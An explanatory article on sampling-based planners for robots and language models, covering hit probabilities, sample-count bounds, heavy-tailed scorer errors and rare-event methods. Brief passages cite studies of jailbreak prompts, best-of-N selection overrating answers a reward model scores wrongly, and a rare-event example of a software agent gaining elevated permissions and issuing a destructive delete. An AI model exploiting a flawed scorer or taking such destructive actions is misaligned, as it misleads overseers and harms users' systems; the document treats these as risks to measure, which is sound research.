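# Rare safe actions in sampling-based planning: whether planners find them, and how to trust one that has never been tried

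## What is a sampling-based planner, and what makes a safe action rare?

A sampling-based planner chooses an action by generating many possible actions at random, using a model to predict the result of each, and carrying out one that is predicted to work well. Engineers use the method to steer robot arms and racing cars, game programs use a version of it to pick moves, and developers of language models use another to pick the best of several answers. The planner needs only a model that it can run forwards, whereas many other optimisers need derivatives, which collisions and friction tend to make unreliable.

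The planner can choose only among the actions it happens to generate, and all its evidence about them comes from the model. These limits matter little when half of all actions are safe, but when only a tiny fraction are, the planner may never generate a safe one, and a modest error in the model may be enough to rank an unsafe action first.

### One loop, many planners

A sampling-based planner works in a loop of four steps, which are draw, simulate, score and choose. It draws candidates, each a single action or a sequence of actions, from a probability distribution called the proposal distribution. It then runs each candidate through a model from the current state to the end of the planning horizon, and each run is called a rollout. The model may be a simulator, written by hand from physics or rules, or a world model, learned from data. A cost function turns each rollout into a number, such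 as the distance left to the goal plus a large penalty for a collision. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions* (Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle, except that the planner also adjusts the proposal distribution after scoring and before drawing again, as many planners do.

Most of the robot planners below work inside model predictive control (MPC). The robot carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, observes the result and plans again, as the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Replanning corrects small prediction errors before they build up, but it doesn't help if the first action does irreversible damage.

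The simplest planner is random shooting, which draws a fixed number of action sequences independently, simulates them all and keeps the one with the lowest cost. The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps the best few, refits the proposal distribution to them and repeats. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the sampled sequences, giving a sequence of cost S the weight exp(−S/λ), where λ is a constant. *MPPI-DBaS* (Wang, Cheng and Tao, 2025) gives the full rule. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the single best sequence, while a larger one blends many into a sequence that the planner has not simulated. For example, a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right can each clear an obstacle while their average drives straight into it.

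These methods grew up as separate algorithms, but Garrett, Yan and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference*, recover all but random shooting by name from one procedure with three settings. The settings are the proposal distribution, the rule that turns scored samples into a plan, and a threshold that decides when to drop poor samples partway through a rollout and copy promising ones in their place. (Random shooting is close to what they call predictive sampling, which draws around the current plan and keeps the best sequence.)

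Roadmap and tree planners instead draw positions of the robot. *Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) describes the basic methods. A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) draws collision-free positions, tries to join each to its nearest neighbours by a short simple path, and keeps the paths that touch no obstacle. The resulting graph can be used for many starts and goals. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) grows outwards from the start. It draws a random position, finds the nearest point already in the tree, extends a branch from there towards the new position, and keeps the branch if it touches no obstacle. In the basic version of both, a yes-or-no collision check replaces simulating and scoring. Several planners of this family are probabilistically complete, meaning that they will find a path as running time goes to infinity, but this doesn't limit how long the search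 may take.

Monte Carlo tree search suits problems made of separate moves, such as board games. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes its four phases. The search follows the existing tree to a promising position, adds a move there, simulates play from that point, and passes the resulting estimate back up the path. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* that it stores statistics on each action to make better-informed choices later. The search therefore concentrates on branches that have done well so far, and may rarely visit a safe line of play that opens with a poor-looking move. A separate rule, the rollout policy, picks the moves during simulated play. *A Comparison of Monte Carlo Tree Search and Mathematical Optimization* (2014) notes that an expert can use this policy to bias the search towards promising areas. When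 the computing budget runs out, the planner executes the action with the best estimated value.

In best-of-N selection, each candidate is a whole answer and the proposal distribution is a language model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates N responses to a prompt and a score function, such as a reward model or a second language model acting as judge, that selects the highest-scoring one. This basic form has no rollout. The score function takes the place of a robot planner's simulator, and its errors affect the selection in the same way.

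### Hit probability belongs to the planner as well as to the world

The hit probability, p, is the chance that one draw from the proposal distribution is an action that is safe in reality. A planner can count only the candidates that its model predicts are safe, and their share of the draws may be larger or smaller than p.

The value of p depends partly on the environment, because a narrower doorway admits fewer paths. It also depends on the length of the sequence. If each of ten steps independently has a 50% chance of being acceptable, only one sequence in 1,024 is acceptable throughout. This helps explain why sampling-based methods scale poorly with the planning horizon and with the number of things to control at once, a weakness that *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* stresses.

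The rest of p depends on the proposal distribution, whose effect can be very large. Garrett and colleagues had a robot push a T-shaped block to a target pose among obstacles. The standard planners drew candidates by adding Gaussian noise to the current plan. The alternative was a short hand-written program in which 40% of draws headed for the block, 20% moved the robot's tip to a random point on a circle around it, and 40% were random steps. With one obstacle, the program reached a 96% success rate from 16 samples per planning round, while the best Gaussian planner reached 81% from 2,048. With seven obstacles and 256 samples, the success rates of three of the four Gaussian planners fell to nearly zero, while those of the planners with the hand-written proposal stayed between 92% and 100%.

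On a real arm, over 20 trials each, the best planner with the new proposal succeeded in 90% and the Gaussian planners in 10–15%. An MPPI-style average over the same new proposal reached 75%, but that is a difference of only three trials from the best planner, too few to say much about averaging. These figures measure success on the whole task after many rounds of replanning, so they don't measure p directly. They do show that an action can be rare for one planner and common for another in the same arena, with the same model. However, somebody had to know that going round the block is useful and write that into the proposal.

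Changing how a planner scores its samples does not make it more likely to draw a safe action. Planners such as MPPI usually handle obstacles through penalties, and *C-Free-Uniform* (2025) argues that penalties leave the sampling distribution essentially unchanged, which is inefficient wherever feasible trajectories are improbable. A heavier penalty ranks crashes lower without producing more candidates that avoid them. Discarding infeasible samples only raises the number the planner has to draw. Wider noise does change the probability of drawing a safe action, but Wang and colleagues observe that while it makes a path through a narrow gap easier to find, it gives coarse, badly tracked paths in open space. Motion planners have long used more selective biases, and Orthey and colleagues describe samplers that favour positions near obstacles because narrow passages lie there.

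For language models, the corresponding idea is coverage. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), the results of best-of-N depend on how well the original model covers high-quality responses. If the model almost never produces a good answer to a prompt, even a perfect scorer will usually have no good answer to select.

### Where a heavy tail can sit

A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, so a few draws can dominate the average. In planning, the term can describe the outcomes of one action, the model's errors across candidates, or the difficulty of different problems, and confusing these leads to the wrong remedy.

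The same action can end differently each time because of gusts, sensor noise or other people. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, plots 100 simulated runs of a robot under a single control policy, and some reach the target while others hit an obstacle or the outer boundary. When failures are rare, ordinary simulation needs many runs to estimate how often they happen, a problem that *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* addresses. The distribution of losses has a heavy tail when the losses also vary so much in size that one run in 10,000 may outweigh all the others together. If every failure is equally bad, the loss has a maximum and the tail is not heavy, however rare the failures are.

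Scoring errors can have a heavy tail even if every action has one fixed outcome. A planner that takes the top-scoring candidate will tend to pick one that the model overrates, and how much this harms results depends on the shape of the error distribution. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested best-of-N on synthetic data. With Gaussian errors, results never got worse as N rose to 512. Laplace errors, whose tail is exactly exponential, produced plateaus but no downturn. With clearly heavy-tailed errors (Student's t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom), performance rose with N and then fell, regardless of how closely score and quality were correlated.

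Light tails are not a complete defence, because those Gaussian errors had the same spread for every candidate. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a case where the scores of right and wrong answers are both Gaussian, but right answers score higher on average and wrong answers are more widely spread. As N grows, best-of-N first improves, then gets worse as the highest-scoring wrong answers overtake the highest-scoring right ones. The kind of error a real scorer makes has to be measured, which is difficult. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) drew 30,000 random token sequences to study the distribution of rewards, but also had to search deliberately for high-reward sequences because plain sampling is an inefficient way to reach the extreme tail.

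Difficulty can also vary widely across problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that make repeated attempts at mathematics problems and at jailbreak prompts, which are meant to break their safety training. On any single problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over a set of problems, progress is much slower and follows a power law, because a small share of problems have a minute chance of success per attempt. The number of attempts a problem needs is therefore heavy-tailed across problems. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such prompts in the jailbreaking test, and its curve departed from the power law as expected. A planner that quickly finds a safe action in the average situation may therefore still have almost no chance of finding one in a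 few others.

Repeating the rollout of one action gives a better estimate of its random outcomes. It does not correct a scoring error that recurs in every rollout, such as one caused by a wrong friction coefficient, or help the planner predict how hard the next situation will be.

### Unfamiliar actions

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a model was trained on, so the model's accuracy on that data is little guide to its accuracy on the input. Suppose engineers log a month of a warehouse robot's driving on dry concrete and train a world model on the logs. The model predicts the robot's position to within a centimetre on further days of the same driving. When the robot reaches a patch of spilled oil, the model still returns a confident-looking path, but the centimetre figure no longer applies because the wheels never slipped in the training data. An action can be out-of-distribution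 too. If the drivers never turned sharply at top speed, the model's prediction for such a turn is a guess even on dry concrete.

Rare actions are often unfamiliar because a planner's samples and its data tend to come from the same kind of behavior. A planner that adds small noise to ordinary driving seldom proposes a violent turn, and a log of ordinary driving seldom contains one. The link is even closer in best-of-N when the data are the language model's own logged responses. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that a large N concentrates selection on high-scoring responses that the model is unlikely to produce, so such data contain few of them. Their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 prompts. As N grew, the score of the selected answer kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This could happen because the scorer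 is least reliable on rare answers, but heavy-tailed errors spread evenly over all answers could also produce it.

Rare actions are not always unfamiliar to the model. Creeping through a gap with two centimetres to spare takes gentle steering at low speed, and the log contains many examples of both. The action is rare only because it allows so little deviation. Data from another source, such as expert demonstrations, can also make a model accurate on actions that the planner almost never draws. Common actions can also be unfamiliar, as all actions are on the oil patch.

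### One safe candidate in 1,000

Suppose the warehouse robot now faces a half-blocked aisle. Its fallback is to stop, a tested action that is available if the planner's choice is rejected. To get its load through, it must find a sequence of speeds and steering angles that avoids hitting anything. Each candidate drawn from its proposal distribution has probability p = 0.001 of being truly safe, so a batch of 1,000 contains one safe candidate on average.

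The robot's model is right about most candidates, but it sometimes misclassifies a safe one as unsafe or an unsafe one as safe. Models with this level of accuracy are normal in practice. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator behind the block-pushing robot represents sliding and twisting friction poorly, but the robot still succeeded in 18 out of 20 trials with frequent replanning.

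The planner can fail because it never samples the safe action. If the model also rejects every action the planner does sample, the failure is visible because the planner returns no action and the robot stops. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a safety filter that overrides the normal controller only when its search finds no safe candidate. A search with too few samples therefore causes unnecessary interventions.

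The planner can also fail by drawing the safe action and misjudging it. If the model wrongly predicts a scrape, the candidate drops out of the ranking. From the outside, this looks the same as never having drawn the action, but drawing more candidates does little to fix it because the model is likely to make the same error on similar ones.

The dangerous failure is choosing a false pass, a candidate that the model predicts is safe but is actually unsafe. This can happen even when the safe action is in the batch and the model has classified it correctly, because a false pass may score better. Any of the 999 unsafe candidates in the batch could be a false pass, and until the robot moves, the planner's report looks the same as for a success.

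## How many samples does it take to draw a rare safe action?

The warehouse robot's batches of 1,000 contain one safe candidate on average, but some contain two or three and others contain none. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N of them miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent sample has a probability p = 0.001 of being safe, a batch of N = 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one safe action. In the other 37% of batches, the robot has no safe action to choose, however good its model is.

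The chance of a complete miss, (1 − p)^N, falls to a small value δ when N = ln δ / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so N ≈ ln(1/δ)/p. For δ = 1% and p = 0.001, the robot needs about 4,600 draws. Cutting the miss probability by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the number of draws, but making the safe action 100 times rarer multiplies it by about 100.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and half the possible inputs are acceptable at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that a single draw is acceptable at every step is then (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Reducing the probability of missing on every draw to 1% takes about 4.8 million draws. Each additional step doubles that number.

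Whether this is too many draws depends on the time available. *Sampling Complexity of Path Integral Methods for Trajectory Optimization* (Yoon, Tao and colleagues, 2022) cites a ground-vehicle controller that simulated 2,500 trajectories per round at 60 rounds a second. When p = 0.001, one round has a 92% chance of containing a safe action. At the same speed, 4.8 million draws take 32 seconds. If the vehicle has to start braking within half a second, it gets only 75,000 draws and a 7% chance of finding a safe 20-step plan. With a processor ten times as fast, the plan could be only about three steps longer for the same chance of success.

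None of these figures allows for scoring errors.

### When the draws are not independent

Independence means that, for a given p, one miss doesn't change the chance that the next draw will miss. The random noise in a batch is usually independent. However, many planners add the noise to a common centre, typically the plan from the previous round, and a badly placed centre makes every draw in the batch more likely to miss.

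Suppose the centre leans towards the passable side of an obstacle one time in ten, when p is 0.01, and towards the blocked side the other nine times, when p is zero. Even a million draws from the same centre will then produce a hit only 10% of the time. The average p is 0.001, as for the warehouse robot, and putting this average into the formula gives a 99% chance of a hit with 4,600 draws. Variation in p always lowers the chance of a hit for a given average, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises. Replanning adds new chances only to the extent that the centre moves between rounds.

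In practice, the probability of drawing a safe action can be exactly zero. Orthey and colleagues point out that contact between a robot and its surroundings can confine acceptable positions to regions with no volume, which random samples have no chance of hitting. For example, a hand wiping a table must stay exactly at the height of the table, and a randomly drawn height will be slightly above or below it. Planners get round this by allowing a small tolerance or by moving each sample onto the surface. A proposal distribution can also rule out the safe action by accident, for instance if an engineer limits the steering noise to gentle turns when only a sharp one avoids the collision.

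Repeated misses don't show whether safe actions are rare or don't exist. After 4,600 misses in a row, a hit probability of 0.001 is implausible, since a run that long would occur only 1% of the time, but a probability of one in a million or zero is still possible. Some motion planners can prove that no path exists by constructing a closed surface around the start or the goal, but Orthey and colleagues note that these methods work on lower-dimensional problems.

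### Success in the limit and success by a deadline

A planner is probabilistically complete if its chance of finding a solution, when one exists, approaches 1 as it draws more samples. Independent draws guarantee this for any p above zero, because the chance of missing the action in all N draws, (1 − p)^N, shrinks to zero as N grows. The guarantee sets no limit on how long the search takes. At 150,000 draws a second, a probabilistically complete planner would need almost a year to find a one-in-a-trillion action with 99% probability. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the planner does if no path exists.

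Roadmap and tree planners have an advantage over planners that draw whole sequences, because they can keep a useful sample and build on it. Suppose a path has to pass through 20 small regions, each with a probability p = 1/1,000 of receiving any given sample. A planner that draws all 20 positions at once has a 10^−60 chance of drawing them all correctly. A roadmap planner needs only one sample in each region, in any order. A given region is still empty after N draws with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that any of the 20 is empty is at most 20 times that. By the same calculation as before, ln(20/δ)/p draws are enough to keep this chance below δ. For a 1% chance of missing a region, that is about 7,600 draws, compared with 4,600 for a single region.

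This calculation assumes the planner can join samples in neighbouring regions. For a robot that can move directly between nearby positions, a straight line often works. For a car or a drone, the planner has to find controls that take the vehicle from one exact state to another, which Orthey and colleagues say can be difficult and computationally demanding. It can instead apply random controls and simulate forwards, but this loses some of the advantage.

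A planner that would find a path given unlimited samples can still run out of time when the path goes through a narrow passage. Orthey and colleagues tested eight planners on six such problems, giving each planner 100 runs with a time limit of up to 300 seconds on a laptop. The problems were a disk passing through a slit, a cylindrical bug escaping from a trap, an object made of two L-shapes going through a square hole, a ring following a helix, a robot arm reaching into a box, and a snake-like robot crawling through a twisted pipe. The most reliable planners, RRT-Connect, which grows one tree from the start and another from the goal, and a variant called TRRT, solved three of the six problems almost every time. No planner solved the snake problem in any run.

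The number of joints alone doesn't explain the failures in the pipe. The snake has ten degrees of freedom. RRT-Connect succeeded in every run on five of six separate reaching tasks, which had between 6 and 31 degrees of freedom, so at least one of those five must have had 14 or more. The researchers left all settings at their defaults, so a tuned planner might do better on the snake. Several of these methods are probabilistically complete, and their failure in the pipe is consistent with that.

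In *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP*, Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024) joined two rooms, each one unit across, by a corridor one unit long, and varied the corridor's width. For each setting they built 100 roadmaps and counted how many contained a path through the corridor. The success rates below are for 1,000 samples per roadmap and a planner that joined samples within a fixed distance of each other.

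| Half-width of corridor | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 0.125 | 100% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0625 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Success drops sharply, and the hit formula alone would not predict where. In three dimensions with the narrowest corridor, and in four dimensions with the middle one, the corridor makes up about 0.8% of the free space. About eight of the 1,000 samples should land in it, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. Yet none of the 200 roadmaps had a path through the corridor, because crossing takes a chain of samples close enough together for the planner to join them. When Shaw and colleagues kept the same number of samples but joined each one to its 32 nearest neighbours instead, the success rates in these two settings rose from zero to 53%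 and 60%. Much of the failure had therefore come from the rule for joining samples.

The same paper proves a bound on how many samples are enough. If every point in the free space is within a distance α of some sample, a planner that joins samples up to 4α apart always finds a path through any passage with a clearance of 2α. Clearance is how far the robot can stray from the path without touching anything. The number of random samples needed for this coverage grows almost in proportion to (1/clearance)^d, where d is the number of dimensions, but only with the logarithm of 1 over the failure probability. This has much the same form as ln(1/δ)/p, with p now the share of the space inside a small ball. Halving the clearance multiplies the number of samples by about four in the plane and by about 64 in six dimensions.

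The bound is far higher than the number of samples a planner needs. For the narrowest corridor in the plane, it gives about 75,000 samples, although 1,000 were enough for 95% success. Shaw and colleagues put the excess at two to three orders of magnitude in the plane and more in higher dimensions. They explain that the proof requires samples to cover every corner of both rooms, which isn't necessary for a robot to cross the corridor.

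The number has also been tested as a rough guide in task and motion planning, where a robot has to solve a series of motion problems and decide how long to spend on each. It saved time for a disk-shaped robot moving objects between two rooms, but the results were weaker for a six-jointed arm packing a container. In both tests the planner was given the width of the gap. Without it, the planner has to start with an estimated width and try smaller ones if that fails.

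### How many samples MPPI needs

A planner that picks the best candidate needs to draw a safe action only once. MPPI averages its samples, so it needs enough good ones to make the average accurate. Researchers have derived several bounds on how many samples this takes, and the bounds at first appear to conflict on whether the number of dimensions matters.

Patil obtains a bound on the required number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of control inputs, the separate quantities, such as motor torques, that the controller sets at each step. The chance that the estimate of one input is off by more than a given amount falls exponentially with the number of samples. With m inputs, the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most m times as large, and a number of extra samples proportional to ln m is enough to cancel that factor. With a permitted failure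 probability of 1% and everything else unchanged, going from 10 inputs to 1,000 raises the required number of samples by at most about 60%.

MPPI gives an action sequence of cost S the weight exp(−S/λ). Patil's bound has the average weight to the fourth power in its denominator. Its numerator also shrinks as the average weight falls, which cancels two of those powers, so the required number of samples grows as one over the average weight squared.

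Suppose a safe candidate has zero cost and an unsafe one has a cost so high that its weight is practically zero. With an accurate model, the average weight is then p. In the 20-step plan, p is one in a million, and each additional input that has to be right makes it smaller. So adding inputs can reduce the average weight exponentially, even though the number of inputs has little effect when the average weight is fixed. Patil proves the bound for linear systems with quadratic costs, a class that doesn't include obstacles.

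The earlier bound by Yoon and colleagues does cover nonlinear systems. It replaces the average weight with exp(−average cost/λ), which is easier to calculate. The required number of samples then grows by a factor of about 7.4 each time the average cost rises by λ. This substitution never understates the number of samples required, but it can overstate it enormously when there are a few good candidates among many bad ones. If 999 candidates in 1,000 incur a collision penalty of 100λ, the one safe candidate keeps the average weight at about 0.001, while the substitute is below 10^−43.

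*Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) gives a sharper result. The sampling error scales as C/√N, where N is the number of samples and C measures how much the weighting changes the proposal distribution. In the all-or-nothing example, C is 1/√p, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/p. This is the same rate as for a first hit, although the total is larger. For example, when p = 0.001, 4,600 draws will almost certainly include at least one safe sample, but averaging over 100 safe samples takes about 100,000 draws.

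For linear systems, *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) separates the sampling error from a bias that remains however many samples the planner draws. The bias arises because the planner takes a weighted average of its samples, and the poorer ones shift that average away from the best plan. Lowering the temperature λ reduces this bias by giving the poorer samples less weight, but it increases the sampling error because fewer samples then contribute much to the average.

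A rare optimum makes this compromise harder. Lei and colleagues' bound on the bias includes a term proportional to exp(−g/λ) divided by the probability of drawing a plan close to the best one, where g is roughly the extra cost of plans further away. If that probability is one in a million, λ has to be below about g/14 for the exponential to offset the division. But their worst-case bound on the sampling error increases rapidly as λ falls, because it contains the factor exp(C²/2λ²), where C is the largest possible cost. The bias bound also assumes that there is a single best plan and that the cost changes gradually with the inputs. The first assumption fails if a robot could pass an obstacle equally well on either side, and the second fails if a penalty appears suddenly on contact.

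Lei and colleagues tested their results on a simulated four-link arm in a narrow passage, planning five steps, or 20 torques, at a time. They compared two proposal distributions with the same spread, one centred on the best plan they could find offline and the other on zero torque. Between 500 and 50,000 samples, the error fell at the predicted rate for both, but it was consistently smaller for the first, as expected for a proposal centred on a plan already known to be good. The rate is more informative, because reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples, which makes adding samples an inefficient way to compensate for a poor centre.

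Two other papers find that the number of samples needed depends strongly on the length of the plan or the number of values in it. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives, in a simplified model, a number of samples that grows exponentially with the planning horizon, even when the proposal is centred on the best plan. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) gives a sufficient number of samples that includes a term raised to the power d/2, where d is the number of values the planner searches over. Halving the permitted error multiplies that number by about 2^d, or a million for 20 values. A sufficient number may be far more than a planner needs in practice, as the roadmap tests showed. But neither result supports the idea that MPPI avoids needing many more samples in high dimensions,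 nor does the logarithm in Patil's bound once the average weight is taken into account.

### How tree search can miss what blind drawing would find

The hit formula does not apply to Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches that have done well and can therefore take longer than blind drawing to find a rare safe line. The best-known version, UCT, chooses the move with the highest sum of its average result and a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. A standard bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of simulations and n is the number that began with this move. Suppose one opening move always earns half a point, while another earns a full point if the next ten two-way choices are all correct and nothing otherwise. Blind drawing finds the full point once in 2,048 sequences on average. In UCT, the second opening usually scores zero, so the search returns to it only when its bonus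 reaches about 0.5, which keeps n at about 8 ln t. After a million simulations, UCT has tried this opening about 110 times and has a 10% chance of having found the winning line.

Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that the delay can be far worse. They constructed trees on which the time UCT needs to find the best outcome grows with depth as a tower of nested exponentials. In 2010, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman described a related problem in chess that they called a search trap, in which a plausible move lets the opponent force a win within a few turns. Most replies to the move are harmless, so its average result looks good until the search concentrates on the one reply that refutes it. For a robot, the equivalent is a manoeuvre that works in nearly every simulated continuation but leaves no escape if a pedestrian steps out.

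### Why the last few situations take so long

A planner in regular use meets many situations, each with its own p. Suppose that p is 0.01 in 99 aisles out of 100 and one in a million in the other. With 1,000 draws per aisle, the robot finds a safe action in 99.0% of aisles. With 100,000 draws, it finds one in 99.1%. The average p is almost 0.01, and with that average the hit formula would predict practically no failures even with 1,000 draws.

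If the hard cases are spread over a range of difficulty, success improves steadily but slowly. After k draws, the situations that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the failure rate depends on how many situations have a p that small. Schaeffer and colleagues work this out exactly. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b), which is a power law. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the success curve implies a density of this kind. (Strictly, the power law applies to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate once failures are few.)

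The exponent b determines how quickly the failure rate falls as the number of draws grows. If p is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, b is 1, and cutting the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many draws. If b is 0.5, it takes 100 times as many. But in a single situation with a fixed p, doubling the draws cuts the miss probability from 1% to 0.01%.

Schaeffer and colleagues used data on the Pythia models' attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems and several other models' responses to 159 jailbreak prompts. Most single-attempt success rates were low, and in some sets the highest was only 0.01 or 0.1. The distributions of these rates had the predicted shape near zero, except for Llama 3 8B, for which no prompts were very hard. If p never falls below some minimum, the decline eventually changes from a power law to a much faster exponential.

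This is hard to apply because the hardest situations are also the hardest to measure. With 10,000 attempts, a problem with p = one in a million will usually show no successes at all. Schaeffer and colleagues count the problems whose p is too small for their samples to measure, and fit a smooth distribution that puts the same share of problems in that range. On synthetic data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes. An engineer could record the share of safe draws in each of many test situations, then use the same approach to forecast how much drawing more samples would help a robot.

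The forecast would still rest on an assumption about the situations with no recorded hits. If p is zero in 1% of aisles, perhaps because the proposal distribution excludes the necessary turn, success levels off at 99%, but a fitted power law would keep predicting improvement. To find out whether success will level off, the engineer has to look for a safe action in the aisles where the planner found none, using another method such as a different proposal distribution or a human driver.

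## Can rare-event methods find a safe action with fewer samples?

Rare-event methods can reduce millions of draws to a few thousand, but only when the planner can measure how close an unsafe action comes to being safe. Engineers developed these methods to estimate how often structures and power networks fail. In planning, the rare event is a safe action, and the planner usually needs to find one rather than estimate its probability.

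To estimate the probability of a rare event, a sampler has to cover all the likely ways the event can happen, in roughly the right proportions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that finding a single path to an event is not enough to estimate its total probability. A planner, however, may need only one path. A method that estimates probabilities poorly can therefore still be good at finding safe actions, and published sample savings for estimation don't carry over directly to planning.

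### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that makes the rare event more likely, then corrects for the change in distribution. Suppose a robot draws a steering value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only values above 4.75 are safe. About one draw in a million is safe. If the robot centres the distribution on 4.75 instead, about half the draws are safe.

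The sampler gives each safe draw x the weight f(x)/g(x), where f is the original probability density and g is the new one, and gives each unsafe draw a weight of zero. The average weight over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the original one-in-a-million probability. A draw at the edge of the safe range gets a weight of about 0.000012, because the new distribution produces it about 80,000 times as often as the original. With 1,000 draws, the typical error is about 7%. Plain sampling would need nearly 190 million draws to match that.

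A planner that only needs a safe action can ignore the weights, since it already has about 500 safe actions. The difficulty is choosing which way to move the distribution, and this example assumes the right direction is already known.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into a part from draws that miss the event and a part from unequal weights among the draws that hit it. In the steering example, unequal weights account for about 80% of the variance. The ideal distribution would draw only from the event and keep the original proportions within it, so that every draw had the same weight. Nobody can write this distribution down in advance, because its formula contains the unknown probability.

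### The cross-entropy method

To find where to move the distribution, CEM refits it in each round to its best few draws, called the elite set. In the steering example, let the score be the steering value itself, so a higher score always means a value closer to the safe range.

With large batches and an elite set of the top 10%, the first elite set has a mean of about 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The second round centres on 1.76, the third on 2.48 and the fourth on 2.77. The spread shrinks by the same factor each time, so the centre never passes 2.98. The planner stalls well short of 4.75 even though the score increased in the right direction throughout.

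Keeping the standard deviation at 1 avoids the stall. The centre moves to 1.76 and then to 3.51, and the third batch of 1,000 contains about 100 safe values, after 3,000 draws in total. Many implementations use a milder fix, such as a minimum spread or a blend of the old and new distributions.

When the aim is to estimate a probability, CEM also uses importance weights in the refit. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) explains how the method moves through a series of increasingly rare events. The weights correct for later batches being drawn from a distribution that has already shifted and narrowed, so the centre can keep advancing. The paper also describes an improved version that replaces the elite cut-off with a smooth function, so that every draw contributes to the refit, not only the best few.

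### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which reliability engineers call subset simulation, divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe the basic procedure. For the warehouse robot, the score could be the deepest overlap between the robot and any obstacle during the rollout. The steps would then be:

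1. Draw 1,000 candidates, simulate them and record the overlap of each.
2. Set a threshold that the best 10% of candidates pass.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors, accepting only changes that still pass the threshold, until there are 1,000 candidates again.
4. Set a stricter threshold and repeat until the threshold is no overlap at all.

Multiplying together the shares that passed at each level gives the estimated probability.

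In the ideal case, the search reaches a one-in-a-million event through six levels, each passed by one draw in ten. With 1,000 draws at each level, it uses 6,000 draws and ends with about 100 safe actions. Its estimate of the event's probability has a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling has a 0.6% chance of finding at least one safe action in 6,000 draws, and needs about 4.6 million draws for a 99% chance.

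Finding one safe action should take even fewer draws. If the draws at each level were independent, 61 per level, or 366 in total, would get through all six levels 99% of the time. But each new candidate is a modified copy of a survivor, so the draws are not independent. With 61 draws, only about six candidates survive a level, and the next level explores little beyond their neighbourhoods. A real search needs a larger batch to keep the candidates varied.

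Garrett and colleagues' planners can apply the same idea within a single rollout by dropping poor samples early, so the robot spends less computing time on plans that have already gone wrong.

### The saving depends on the score

Splitting and CEM both need a score that improves as candidates get closer to the safe region. If the robot's simulator returns only "collision" or "no collision", all 1,000 candidates in the first batch will almost certainly collide and get the same score. There is then no best 10% to keep, so the robot again needs 4.6 million draws.

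One perfect score for a partly finished plan would be its probability of eventually succeeding. Yang and colleagues explain why this score can't be obtained in practice for language models. Computing it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, has about 10^47 possible outputs of only ten tokens (words or parts of words). The score at the start is also the probability the method is meant to estimate. Training another model to predict the score is also difficult because ordinary samples contain almost no successes to learn from.

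Their answer is to keep the yes-or-no test as the definition of the event and guide the search with a separate, approximate score. In their example, the event is a software agent gaining elevated permissions and then issuing a destructive delete command. A score for issuing the command, with or without the permissions, can steer the search towards the full event. If the score also favours some harmless outputs, the search wastes draws on them. If the score ignores some routes to the event, the search may never explore them, which is worse.

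A robot could use the same arrangement, scoring how well a path lines up with the gap and leaving the final decision to the collision check.

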